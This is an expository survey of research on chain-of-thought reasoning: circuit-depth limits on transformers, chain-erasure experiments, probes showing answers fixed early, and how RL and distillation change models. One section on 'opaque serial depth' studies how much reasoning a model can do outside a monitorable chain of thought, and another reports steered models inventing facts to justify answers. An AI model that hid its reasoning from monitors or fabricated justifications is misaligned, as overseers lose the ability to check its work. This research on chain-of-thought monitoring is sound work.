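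The depth theorem concerns imitation. Suppose a shallow procedure writes chains that look like the model's own. Let $\eta$ be the average distance between the two sets of chains, on a scale from 0 if they have identical distributions to 1 if they never overlap. Then

$$\text{accuracy with the model's chain} - \text{ceiling} \leq \eta$$

The proof replaces the model's chains with the imitator's. This lowers accuracy by at most $\eta$, and the resulting computation is shallow, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. For example, if a model gets 90% of long A5 products right, the distance $\eta$ must be at least 0.88. It also follows that no training method can compress the chain for such a task into a fixed number of tokens that suffices for every input length.

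The locality theorem nearly restates the setup. The model answers in one pass after the chain ends, so a shallow circuit must be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished chain. The theorem does not show how early in the chain the answer becomes fixed. A shallow circuit can also check some chains. In the shuffle example, each line follows from the one before, so one pass could check every line at once, although a single pass is unlikely to produce all the lines of a long chain.

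### What depends on an unproved conjecture

The three theorems themselves need no unproved assumption, because they compare accuracy with the ceiling, whatever it is. The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different enters when He and colleagues put the ceiling for A5 at chance. Their introduction credits this to a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola without mentioning any condition, but their appendix makes clear that Miles and Viola also assumed the conjecture. (He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger version, in which shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length.)

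The Miles and Viola result shows that if shallow circuits fail on some lists, they do no better than guessing on random ones. The proof works by disguising a hard list as a random one. A random permutation and its inverse, which cancel out, are inserted between each pair of neighbours, and each is multiplied into the neighbour beside it. With random permutations at the two ends as well, the new list looks completely random, but one can still recover the original product from the new one. If a shallow circuit did even slightly better than chance on random lists, one could run it on many disguised copies of the hard list at once and work out the right answer from the pattern of its outputs. That larger circuit would still be shallow, which contradicts the assumption that shallow circuits fail on the hard list.

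The conjecture still appears to be open in December 2026, although AI systems have proved several major results in neighbouring areas. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described proving strong limits on TC0 as a central open problem. A proof that VP ≠ VNP, which limits how efficiently additions and multiplications can compute certain polynomials, followed in November. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

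Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes another possible advance from November. Two researchers noticed that a long OpenAI preprint appears to prove that checking a list for duplicates needs a number of gates that grows faster than the input size, even when circuits can have any depth. This would be the first such proof for a natural problem of this kind, but specialists have yet to verify it. Even a confirmed proof wouldn't help here, because a shallow circuit can check for duplicates by comparing every pair of items at once. The separation also needs a far stronger bound that exceeds every power of $n$.

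Researchers have had such bounds for AC0 since the 1980s. *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024) explains that progress stalled at TC0 because the methods that worked on weaker circuits cannot prove the bounds needed, a barrier that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified.

He and colleagues also give a version of their results that doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the transformer stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, a forward pass is in AC0, and parity replaces A5 as the hard problem. Accuracy on parity is then at most 50% plus an amount that shrinks almost exponentially with input length. However, this version describes a transformer too imprecise to count over long inputs. With $\log n$ bits per number, a single pass can in principle compute parity perfectly.

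### Erasing the chain in small networks

He and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, to compute products in several groups. Three of the groups have 60 members each, so guessing is right 1.7% of the time in each. Z60 works like a dial with 60 positions. A4 × Z5 is more complicated, but shallow circuits for it exist. Some networks learned to write the running product after each item, and others had to answer directly.

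| Group | Ceiling | Trained with a chain | Same network, chain erased | Trained without a chain, 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 100% |
| A4 × Z5 | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 25% |
| A5 | 1.7% | 100% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The results for A5 match the prediction closely. With a chain, the networks answered correctly at every length up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens, or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. It fell just as far in networks also trained with reinforcement learning.

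But accuracy also fell to chance on Z60, which a network trained without a chain solves perfectly. A large drop after erasing the chain therefore shows only that this network depends on it. To show that the task requires a chain, researchers need either a known limit on what a network can do without one or a serious attempt to train a network to answer directly.

The 25% accuracy on A4 × Z5 reflects a different limit, because a shallow circuit can solve the whole problem but the networks didn't learn one in training. They learned only the part of the answer that counting can determine, which narrows 60 possibilities to four, and guessed among those.

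### Long enough for the limit to matter

At any single input length, a large enough shallow circuit can store all the answers, so the theorems set no limit at a particular length. Experiments have to show where the limit begins to matter. He and colleagues gave networks without a chain the correct running product at every position during training, then measured how far into a random A5 list they could keep track:

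| Layers | Items tracked correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

These limits barely changed with the length of the whole list. Since the longest lists had 128 items, the figure for eight layers could be an underestimate. Doubling the number of layers almost quadrupled the reach, so even a modest network can track a fairly long list in one pass if it learns how during training. Large language models have dozens of layers. A reader pointed out in the comments on Computational Complexity (2025) that results about ever longer inputs are hard to match to real systems.

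Most everyday problems have only a few dependent steps, so the depth limit alone doesn't explain why language models fail on them. He and colleagues gave the A5 problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The prompt listed 60 orientations of an object, a starting orientation, a series of rotations, and a table of what each rotation did to every orientation. Without a chain, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. Combining four permutations in pairs takes two rounds, well within the depth of such a network. The models did equally badly on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 100%. They had probably never learned to do this kind of lookup internally.

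Writing a chain of thought didn't make the models reliable either. Qwen3-32B scored 62% with four rotations and 29% with eight, and no model scored above 7.5% with more than eight. If errors were independent, an error rate of 11 to 14% per rotation would produce the first two scores. He et al. connect the decline to their depth theorem, but the chains could run to 2,048 tokens or more, far more than one token per rotation, so mistakes in individual steps are a likelier cause.

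A test with shorter chains gives more evidence that learning is a separate obstacle. The researchers trained small networks to write only some of the running products, such as every second or every fourth. These networks all stayed at chance, while those that wrote every product succeeded. The theorem doesn't predict this, since a chain half as long as the list still grows with the list, and combining one extra permutation per pass takes little depth. The same kind of four-layer network had tracked about 30 items in one pass when it received the right answer at every position. Training on final answers can also produce step-by-step reasoning, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that this depends on suitable data.

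### Erasing and shuffling on mathematics problems

Nobody knows the ceiling for competition mathematics, but He and colleagues ran similar tests on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition with harder problems. They used three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models and Qwen3-32B, all of which write long chains of thought. They edited a finished chain, then forced the model to answer immediately.

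Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, it lowered accuracy by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 points on AIME 2025. With filler, the models still got 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 answers right, and the largest model scored highest. Larger models solved more problems without a chain but gained about as much from having one.

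Here too, the fall in accuracy shows that the models depend on their chains, but it does not show that the problems are serial. The models had learned to answer after a chain, and the test gave them no chance to work another way. A model trained to answer directly might do better, as the networks on Z60 did.

Keeping part of the chain shows what the models use it for when they answer. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME:

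| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Problems whose answer already appears in that part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The two percentages rise together, which suggests that a model forced to answer early mostly copies an answer it has already written. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any test, which fits this explanation because the shuffled chain still contains the sentence that states the answer. The order may still have mattered while the model was writing the chain, before the shuffle, because it could use each sentence to write the next.

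Shuffling individual tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to zero on AIME and to 33% on MATH-500, although the answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He et al. argue that putting the tokens back in order is serial work, which a single forward pass cannot do. A simpler explanation is that the shuffle destroys the information. A short answer such as 12 can appear by chance among thousands of scrambled tokens, and nothing marks it as the conclusion.

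### Filler tokens and looped layers

A row of dots gives a model more positions to compute with, though not more layers. This helps if a problem splits into many independent parts. For example, a model could find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero by checking different triples at different dots and combining the results in a later layer. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use filler to solve problems of this kind that they could not solve without it, although they needed special training. Filler cannot raise accuracy above the ceiling, because its content is fixed in advance and carries no result from one pass to the next.

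A looped transformer adds depth by feeding the output of a block of layers back in as the block's input, which repeats the same operations without writing any tokens. A related method, latent chain of thought, feeds a whole activation back into the model in place of a token. He et al. prove that the ceiling still applies when the number of loops or latent steps is fixed. To get past it, that number has to grow with the input.

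The depth may not have to grow fast. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is enough for problems such as multiplying a sequence of permutations. By combining pairs, a looped network could in principle multiply 1,024 permutations in about ten rounds, while a chain of running products needs 1,024 entries. Each latent step can also carry much more information than a token. The theorems show that long serial problems require depth that grows with the input, but this depth has to come from written text only if the model has no other loop, as in a standard transformer.

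### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure how much serial computation a real architecture can do without showing it in a chain of thought. They are interested in this for safety reasons, because people can monitor a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought only if the reasoning has to appear there.

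Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of elementary operations between one point that people can interpret and the next, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the original computation. The interpretable points are usually the input and output tokens. An elementary operation combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Adding $n$ numbers therefore takes about $\log_2 n$ operations in sequence, because the circuit adds them in pairs.

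A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a nonlinear function, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by their weights in one parallel step, adds the results in pairs in two steps, and applies the function in one step, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, for a depth of 3.

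Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from the network as built. For Gemma 3 27B with an input of $T$ tokens, the bound is

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

which comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum input length. For Gemma 3 1B, the bound at its maximum is 4,490. Lengthening the 27B model's input from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 adds only 140 operations, or about 1%. The depth still grows slightly with length, unlike that of a TC0 circuit, because the measure counts a long addition as several operations where TC0 allows a single gate to take any number of inputs.

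A depth of 11,662 works out at nearly 190 operations for each of the model's 62 layers, and most of these operations are parts of large sums. The number of useful reasoning steps is therefore far smaller than 11,662. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, needed most of its layers for one short piece of arithmetic. The bound is more useful for comparing designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find, for instance, that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feedforward units for each token, probably have a lower opaque depth than models that use all of them.

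Larger differences come from how information moves between tokens. If $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the number of coordinates in an activation and $T$ the number of tokens, the hidden depth of a standard transformer grows in proportion to $L(\log T + \log D)$. In a recurrent network, which passes an activation directly from each token to the next, it grows in proportion to $(L+T)\log D$, so when $T$ is much larger than $L$, doubling the length of the text nearly doubles the possible hidden depth. If people can't interpret the steps of a latent chain of thought, each step can add as much hidden depth as a whole forward pass. Hidden depth is unbounded if the model can read and write a memory that nobody can interpret.

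All of these figures depend on what the person calculating them counts as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and considering what training rewarded. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people is likely to mean what it appears to mean. Training that rewards only correct answers does less to keep the chain readable, and if the chain became unreadable, the opaque depth would extend across all of it.

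## When the answer is settled during a chain of thought

Reasoning models usually write a chain of thought even when they could solve the problem without one. To find out when a model settles on its answer, researchers try to predict that answer from only the first part of the chain.

### Three ways to predict the final answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of predicting the answer a model would eventually give, whether or not that answer was correct. They tested the methods on two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The four-option questions came from a corrected version of the MMLU exam and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

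Forced answering cuts the chain at some point, adds the text that normally introduces the answer, and reads off the model's probabilities for the four letters. The second method uses a monitor, another language model that reads the chain so far and names the answer the chain is heading towards. The monitor was told not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour any option.

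The third method is an attention probe, which combines the activations from all the tokens so far. Like an attention head, it takes a weighted average of them, which it then classifies. In simplified form,

$$a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot h_s}}, \qquad p(\text{answer}) = \text{softmax}\Big(W\sum_t a_t h_t\Big)$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ in one layer, and training chooses $q$ and $W$. Boppana and colleagues trained these probes on chains cut at random points, so that they would work at any length.

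An ordinary linear probe, which reads one token at a time, predicted R1's answers on MMLU 31.9% of the time, close to the roughly 28% expected from guessing. The attention probe scored 88.0%, averaged over all positions in the chain. The linear probe probably did worse because only some tokens carry information about the answer, and a probe limited to one arbitrary token usually misses them.

Because the attention probe is more flexible, it might compute some answers itself. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2% on new questions. But random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so this result was inevitable. Forced answering provides better evidence because it uses no trained probe, and it also recovered many of R1's answers early.

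### Writing on after the answer is predictable

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were already accurate when the chain began, but the monitor could not identify the answer until later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning that the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

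On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with lower accuracy and improved together as the chain went on. To summarise the contrast, the researchers measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the chain and took the difference between the rates:

| Model and questions | Probe vs monitor | Forced answering vs monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
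| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These numbers are differences between slopes, so they don't measure how far the probe is ahead of the monitor. If the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over a chain while the monitor's rises from 20% to 95%, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.75 and the gap is 0.65. If the probe rises from 60% to 90% and the monitor from 30% to 60%, the gap is zero, although the probe is 30 points ahead throughout. R1's gap of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore doesn't show that R1 had no early answers. At the start of these chains, the probe and forced answering both failed to predict the final answer on about 40% of questions. Two independent random guesses would both fail on 56%, so some of the answers were predictable from the beginning.

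Model size had a similar effect to difficulty. On MMLU, the best probe's average accuracy was 55% for a 1.5-billion-weight model trained to imitate R1, 73% for a 32-billion-weight one, and 88% for R1 itself. For the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the chain. A larger model can recall more answers, so the same question is easier for it. Many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-weight models failed, perhaps because their training was unstable, so the results for those sizes are less certain.

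If the answer is settled early, stopping the chain there should do little harm. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached a chosen confidence, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract gives different savings, of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. Even on GPQA-Diamond's harder questions, then, the model often wrote much more than it needed to reach its answer.

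### Backtracking and "aha" moments

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "actually" and then change course, and training strengthens this habit. If they did this just as often when their answer was never in doubt, a reader could infer little about their uncertainty from such passages.

Boppana and colleagues had the monitor model label three kinds of turning point: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They classed a response as confident if the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. By this measure, 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses were confident. These had 2.0 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other responses. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

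According to the abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The rates support only the weaker claim that turning points are about twice as common when the model is less confident. R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that roughly 85% of its turning points came from less confident responses, but so did about 72% of all steps. A response could also count as less confident without any large shift, for example if the probe stayed near 70% throughout.

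If turning points reflect changes in the model's internal state, they should also occur close to those changes. The researchers looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the probe's leading answer and checked whether a turning point followed within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a jump. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS gave different results again. The results also changed substantially with the jump size and window length, so they don't establish whether the internal change or the written one usually comes first.

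In some cases, the two clearly coincide. One question asked what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3, given a tuple whose first item is "abcd". In Python 2 this prints "abcd", but in Python 3 it is an error because `print` needs brackets. The probe predicted the Python 2 answer from the start, and its confidence in it rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions and rejected that answer, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same point.

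### Sub-answers that form as the model writes

Arithmetic gives a clearer view of when a model computes something, because researchers know which intermediate results it needs. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write the chain, which for this problem runs:

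1. A = 1 + B
2. B = 2 + 3
3. B = 5
4. A = 1 + B
5. A = 1 + 5
6. A = 6

Every chain had the same layout, so the researchers could train a separate linear probe for each token position. This avoids the problem that made linear probes fail on R1, where a given position could contain anything.

Before the chain of thought began, the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B recovered the value of B 50.5% of the time and the value of A 17.9% of the time. The probe for B passed 90% only as the model reached "B = 5", and the probe for A only as it reached "A = 6". The values became recoverable in the same order in all nine models tested, which had 3 to 34 billion weights. When a problem included a third variable that the answer didn't depend on, no probe on Qwen2.5-7B recovered its value more than 44% of the time, so the model seems to have done little to compute it.

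The researchers then patched in activations from a different problem without changing the written chain. Patching parts of the chain could make the model give the other problem's answer, while patching the question had little effect. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it depended on the activations at "B = 5" and hardly at all on those at "B = 2 + 3", so it was reusing the stored result instead of adding 2 and 3 again. This clearly meets the definition of deliberate reasoning used here, at least for problems of up to three steps with single-digit numbers.

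The format also affects when the model computes. When the worked examples gave the answer immediately, with no chain, Qwen2.5-7B still got 77.8% of these two-step problems right. In this format, the best probe before the answer recovered A 40.8% of the time, more than double the rate with the full chain. So the model could often do both steps internally, but it did less in advance when it could write them out.

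### How far ahead the model looks

In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 tasks to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the chain. They probed Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the tasks.

In one task, parity, the models had to determine whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. They solved it by going through the list and keeping count. As the smaller model counted the digits just before the last one, the probe gave the right answer an average probability of 0.49 to 0.51, no better than chance. After the last digit, it rose to 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94.

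Parity is a good test of looking ahead because one more matching digit reverses the answer. To know the answer one digit early, a model would only have to find the last digit in the question and include it in the count, but the probes found no sign that either model did this. In another task, the models had to follow links to find out whether two points were on the same loop, and the answer became decodable only once the written chain had completed a path or a loop.

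On commonsense questions, by contrast, the probe's accuracy rose sharply near the start of the chain. For most tasks, however, early activations predicted the chain's length poorly. They did predict it for parity, but counting through a longer list takes a longer chain, so the probe could succeed by detecting the length of the list rather than a plan.

### Uncertainty over a whole chain

A model may settle on an answer early and be wrong, so *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) treats the timing of an answer and its correctness as separate questions. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) address correctness in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, using changes in a model's uncertainty as it writes.

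They measured uncertainty at every token in three ways. The first was entropy, and the second was $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when $p$ is 0.5. The third estimated how much that probability would vary if the model's weights were slightly different. They applied each measure to the next token and to the eventual answer, which gave six curves. They summarized each curve with five numbers: its average level early, midway and late in the chain, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right.

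On GSM8K school mathematics problems, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, it ranged from 0.519 to 0.799, and for two of the models it was at most 0.55. On GSM8K, using only the first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of up to 0.801, but 300 tokens may not be very early, because some models solve such problems in a few hundred tokens.

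Uncertainty was generally higher in chains that led to wrong answers. It is less clear how the shape of its decline differed between correct and incorrect chains. According to the abstract, uncertainty falls more steeply and less linearly in correct chains, but according to the discussion, the fall is steeper and more linear in incorrect ones. The detailed results mostly show a smaller fall in incorrect chains. The decline was more linear in correct chains for Llama 3.1, but in incorrect chains for the reasoning models.

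Averaging over a whole chain can also hide where the model was unsure, because most tokens are routine continuations. Xu and colleagues found that a few tokens can predict correctness better than the whole chain. For Qwen3-32B, whose chains averaged more than 7,000 tokens, a score based on the probabilities of all tokens predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.72. Using only the 100 least probable tokens raised this to 0.78.

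### A first guess or a finished computation

The timing results are consistent with each other if a model often has a first guess before it starts to write. For a question that depends mainly on recall, the guess is usually right and the chain of thought changes little. In parity tasks, the model has no useful basis for a guess until it has counted the digits. GPQA-Diamond questions would fall in between, since they require both knowledge and several steps.

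Xu and colleagues found some evidence that the early answer is only a guess. On almost every task, the answers a probe decoded near the start of a chain of thought were less accurate than those the same model gave when told to skip the chain, and much less accurate than those it gave after a full chain. If the model had already done the reasoning internally, the early answers should have been about as accurate as the final ones. But the early answers could also be less accurate because the probe missed some of the information.

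They also had the model skip the chain of thought whenever the probe was very confident at the start. Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of the commonsense questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the parity problems, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. The probe could therefore identify some questions for which the first guess was enough.

A first guess can still influence the reasoning that follows. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers decoded the model's final answer from its activations before the chain began, then steered the model along the direction they had used to decode it. This changed the answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from its reasons. The researchers interpret the direction as representing concepts relevant to the question that are enough to determine the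 answer, rather than a dedicated signal for the answer.

A probe can also appear to detect the model's final choice when it is only detecting the option the model is about to mention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on puzzles with several possible answers, using the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong one. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the option about to appear 96.6% of the time. A similar probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with about 19% for guessing. In an exploratory test, replacing the activation with one from just before a different option changed which option the model mentioned next in 70% of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5%.

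This confusion probably does not explain the early answers on MMLU. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an attention probe and found the opposite pattern, in which the final answer was easier to decode than the next option the model would mention. The probe identified the final answer 73% of the time before the model had mentioned it and 90% of the time afterwards. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

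### Guesses that change, and checks that don't

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked each model's guesses through whole chains of thought by forcing an answer after every sentence. They tested three reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science problems, leaving out any that a model could answer correctly without a chain. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest jump in a chain was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

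Before the jump, many chains passed through a confident guess at a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69. Chains with such guesses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. After the jump, the forced answer rarely changed, although the models often went on to check their work. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

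To test this, they altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME problems. Altering 20% of the numbers after the jump left the answer unchanged in 95% of cases. When they cut the chain at the jump and altered 20% of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in only 61% of cases. The comparison is uneven because in the first test the model still had the intact reasoning from before the jump. Altering half of the numbers after the jump changed 28% of the answers, so the model was still using that text.

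Forced answering also shows only what the model would say if interrupted, when it might otherwise have continued to consider alternatives. And a check can be useful even if it doesn't change the answer. If someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, the second sum was still useful because it would have caught a mistake in the first.

These experiments gave different results on whether the task or the model matters more. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family had the larger effect. Gemma 4 26B typically settled on its answer 13% to 23% of the way through the chain, and gpt-oss-20b at 43% to 68%. Part of the difference from Boppana and colleagues' results may come from the choice of problems, because leaving out those that a model can solve without a chain removes the easiest ones, where performative reasoning is most common.

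In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven sets of problems. At each step they checked whether the model's layers already gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, with larger differences between tasks than between models. For Qwen2.5-32B, agreement was 90% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 4% on a planning task. But on MMLU-Pro alone, agreement ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 27B to 92% for a small model trained to imitate R1, so the effect of the task also depends on the model.

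## What training for reasoning adds to a model

Developers turn base models into reasoning models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems with known answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate chains of thought written by a stronger reasoning model. Either method could give the model new abilities or teach it when to use abilities it already has.

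To find out which, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models, a method they call constructive model diffing. If a base model with a few simple additions performs like the reasoning model, those additions capture much of what training changed. They studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, trained with RL alone. Four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B was trained with both RL and distillation.

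### Sorting sentences into categories

Venhoff and colleagues first needed a list of the kinds of step that reasoning models take. They collected about 430,000 sentences from the models' answers to exam questions and averaged the activations within each sentence. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

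$x$ is a sentence's average activation, and training brings the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to it as possible. TopK keeps the three largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, so each sentence uses at most three directions. Dictionaries in this field often have tens of thousands of directions, but the final ones here had only 5 to 15, so each direction had to cover a broad category of sentence. A language model then named each category after reading examples from it, with names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Generating Candidate Answers".

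To check the language model's category names, a person labelled one model's 15 categories from the examples alone. Eight labels matched, six partly matched and one did not. Where the labels differed, the person tended to describe the subject matter ("Calculate physical properties"), while the language model tended to describe a type of reasoning ("Applying Known Formulas"). Some categories may therefore reflect a sentence's subject matter as much as its role in the reasoning.

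The categories seemed stable when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starts. On average, 93% of the directions had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But the researchers mention that directions within a single autoencoder were often nearly parallel, so even two different categories could pass this test.

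### A base model with a guide

The next step was to find a steering vector for each category. The researchers fed the reasoning model's chains of thought to the base model and marked every position where the base model's preferred next token differed from the one in the chain. They labelled each marked position with the category that was most active in the reasoning model. Then they trained a vector $v_c$ for each category $c$, along with a small network that sets its strength $\alpha_c$, to make the base model predict the token in the chain:

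$$\tilde h = h + \alpha_c(h)\,v_c$$

The activation $h$ comes from about 37% of the way through the base model, whose own weights stay fixed.

The resulting hybrid writes an answer one token at a time:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks the category that is most active in the reasoning model.
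4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation and writes the token that the base model now prefers.

The measure of success is how much of the gap between the two original models the hybrid closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning model accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

On GSM8K, for example, the 32-billion-weight base model scored 69.5%, its RL-trained version 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%. The hybrid therefore recovered 94% of the gap between the other two. The table averages this measure over GSM8K, MATH-500 and another 1,000 mathematics problems.

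| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 95% | 5–7% |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 81% | 5–9% |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 62% | 6–7% |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −2% | 12–16% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 19% | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 20% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 20% | 22–29% |

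The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for RL-trained models while steering roughly 5 to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% recovery for distilled models, but that average includes QwQ, and the four purely distilled models average about 8%. The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation gives it new ones.

The 32B models give the fairest comparison because all three have the same base model and score between 95% and 99% on MATH-500. The base model scored about 61%. The hybrid reached 81.8% with guidance from the RL-trained model, but only about 66% with guidance from either of the others. The smaller models are harder to compare. At 1.5B, the distilled and RL-trained models started from different base models, and the distilled one scored 93.4% on MATH-500 while the RL-trained one scored 58.6%.

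Four ablations tested which parts of the hybrid matter. The complete hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500 for both ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B.

- With a randomly chosen category at each steered position, it recovered 20 to 28%.
- With the right category but random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below the base model's, for a recovery of −28% in the smaller model and −13% in the larger one.
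- With both the vectors and the categories random, so that only the strength of the steering was meaningful, recovery was −8% and −1%.
- With steering at random positions, it was −8% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one.

The hybrid therefore needs the learned vectors and benefits from the right choice of category and position.

### How much the guide contributes

The hybrid uses the reasoning model at every token, which weakens the conclusion that the base model can already reason. If the hybrid copied the reasoning model's preferred token whenever the two models disagreed, it would reproduce the reasoning model's answer exactly, because all the other tokens already match. Training the vectors pushes the base model towards those same tokens. When the reasoning model was trained with RL, it and the base model agree on roughly 88 to 95% of tokens, so the vectors only have to correct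 the rest. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also finds that RL substantially changes the next-token probabilities at only a small fraction of positions.

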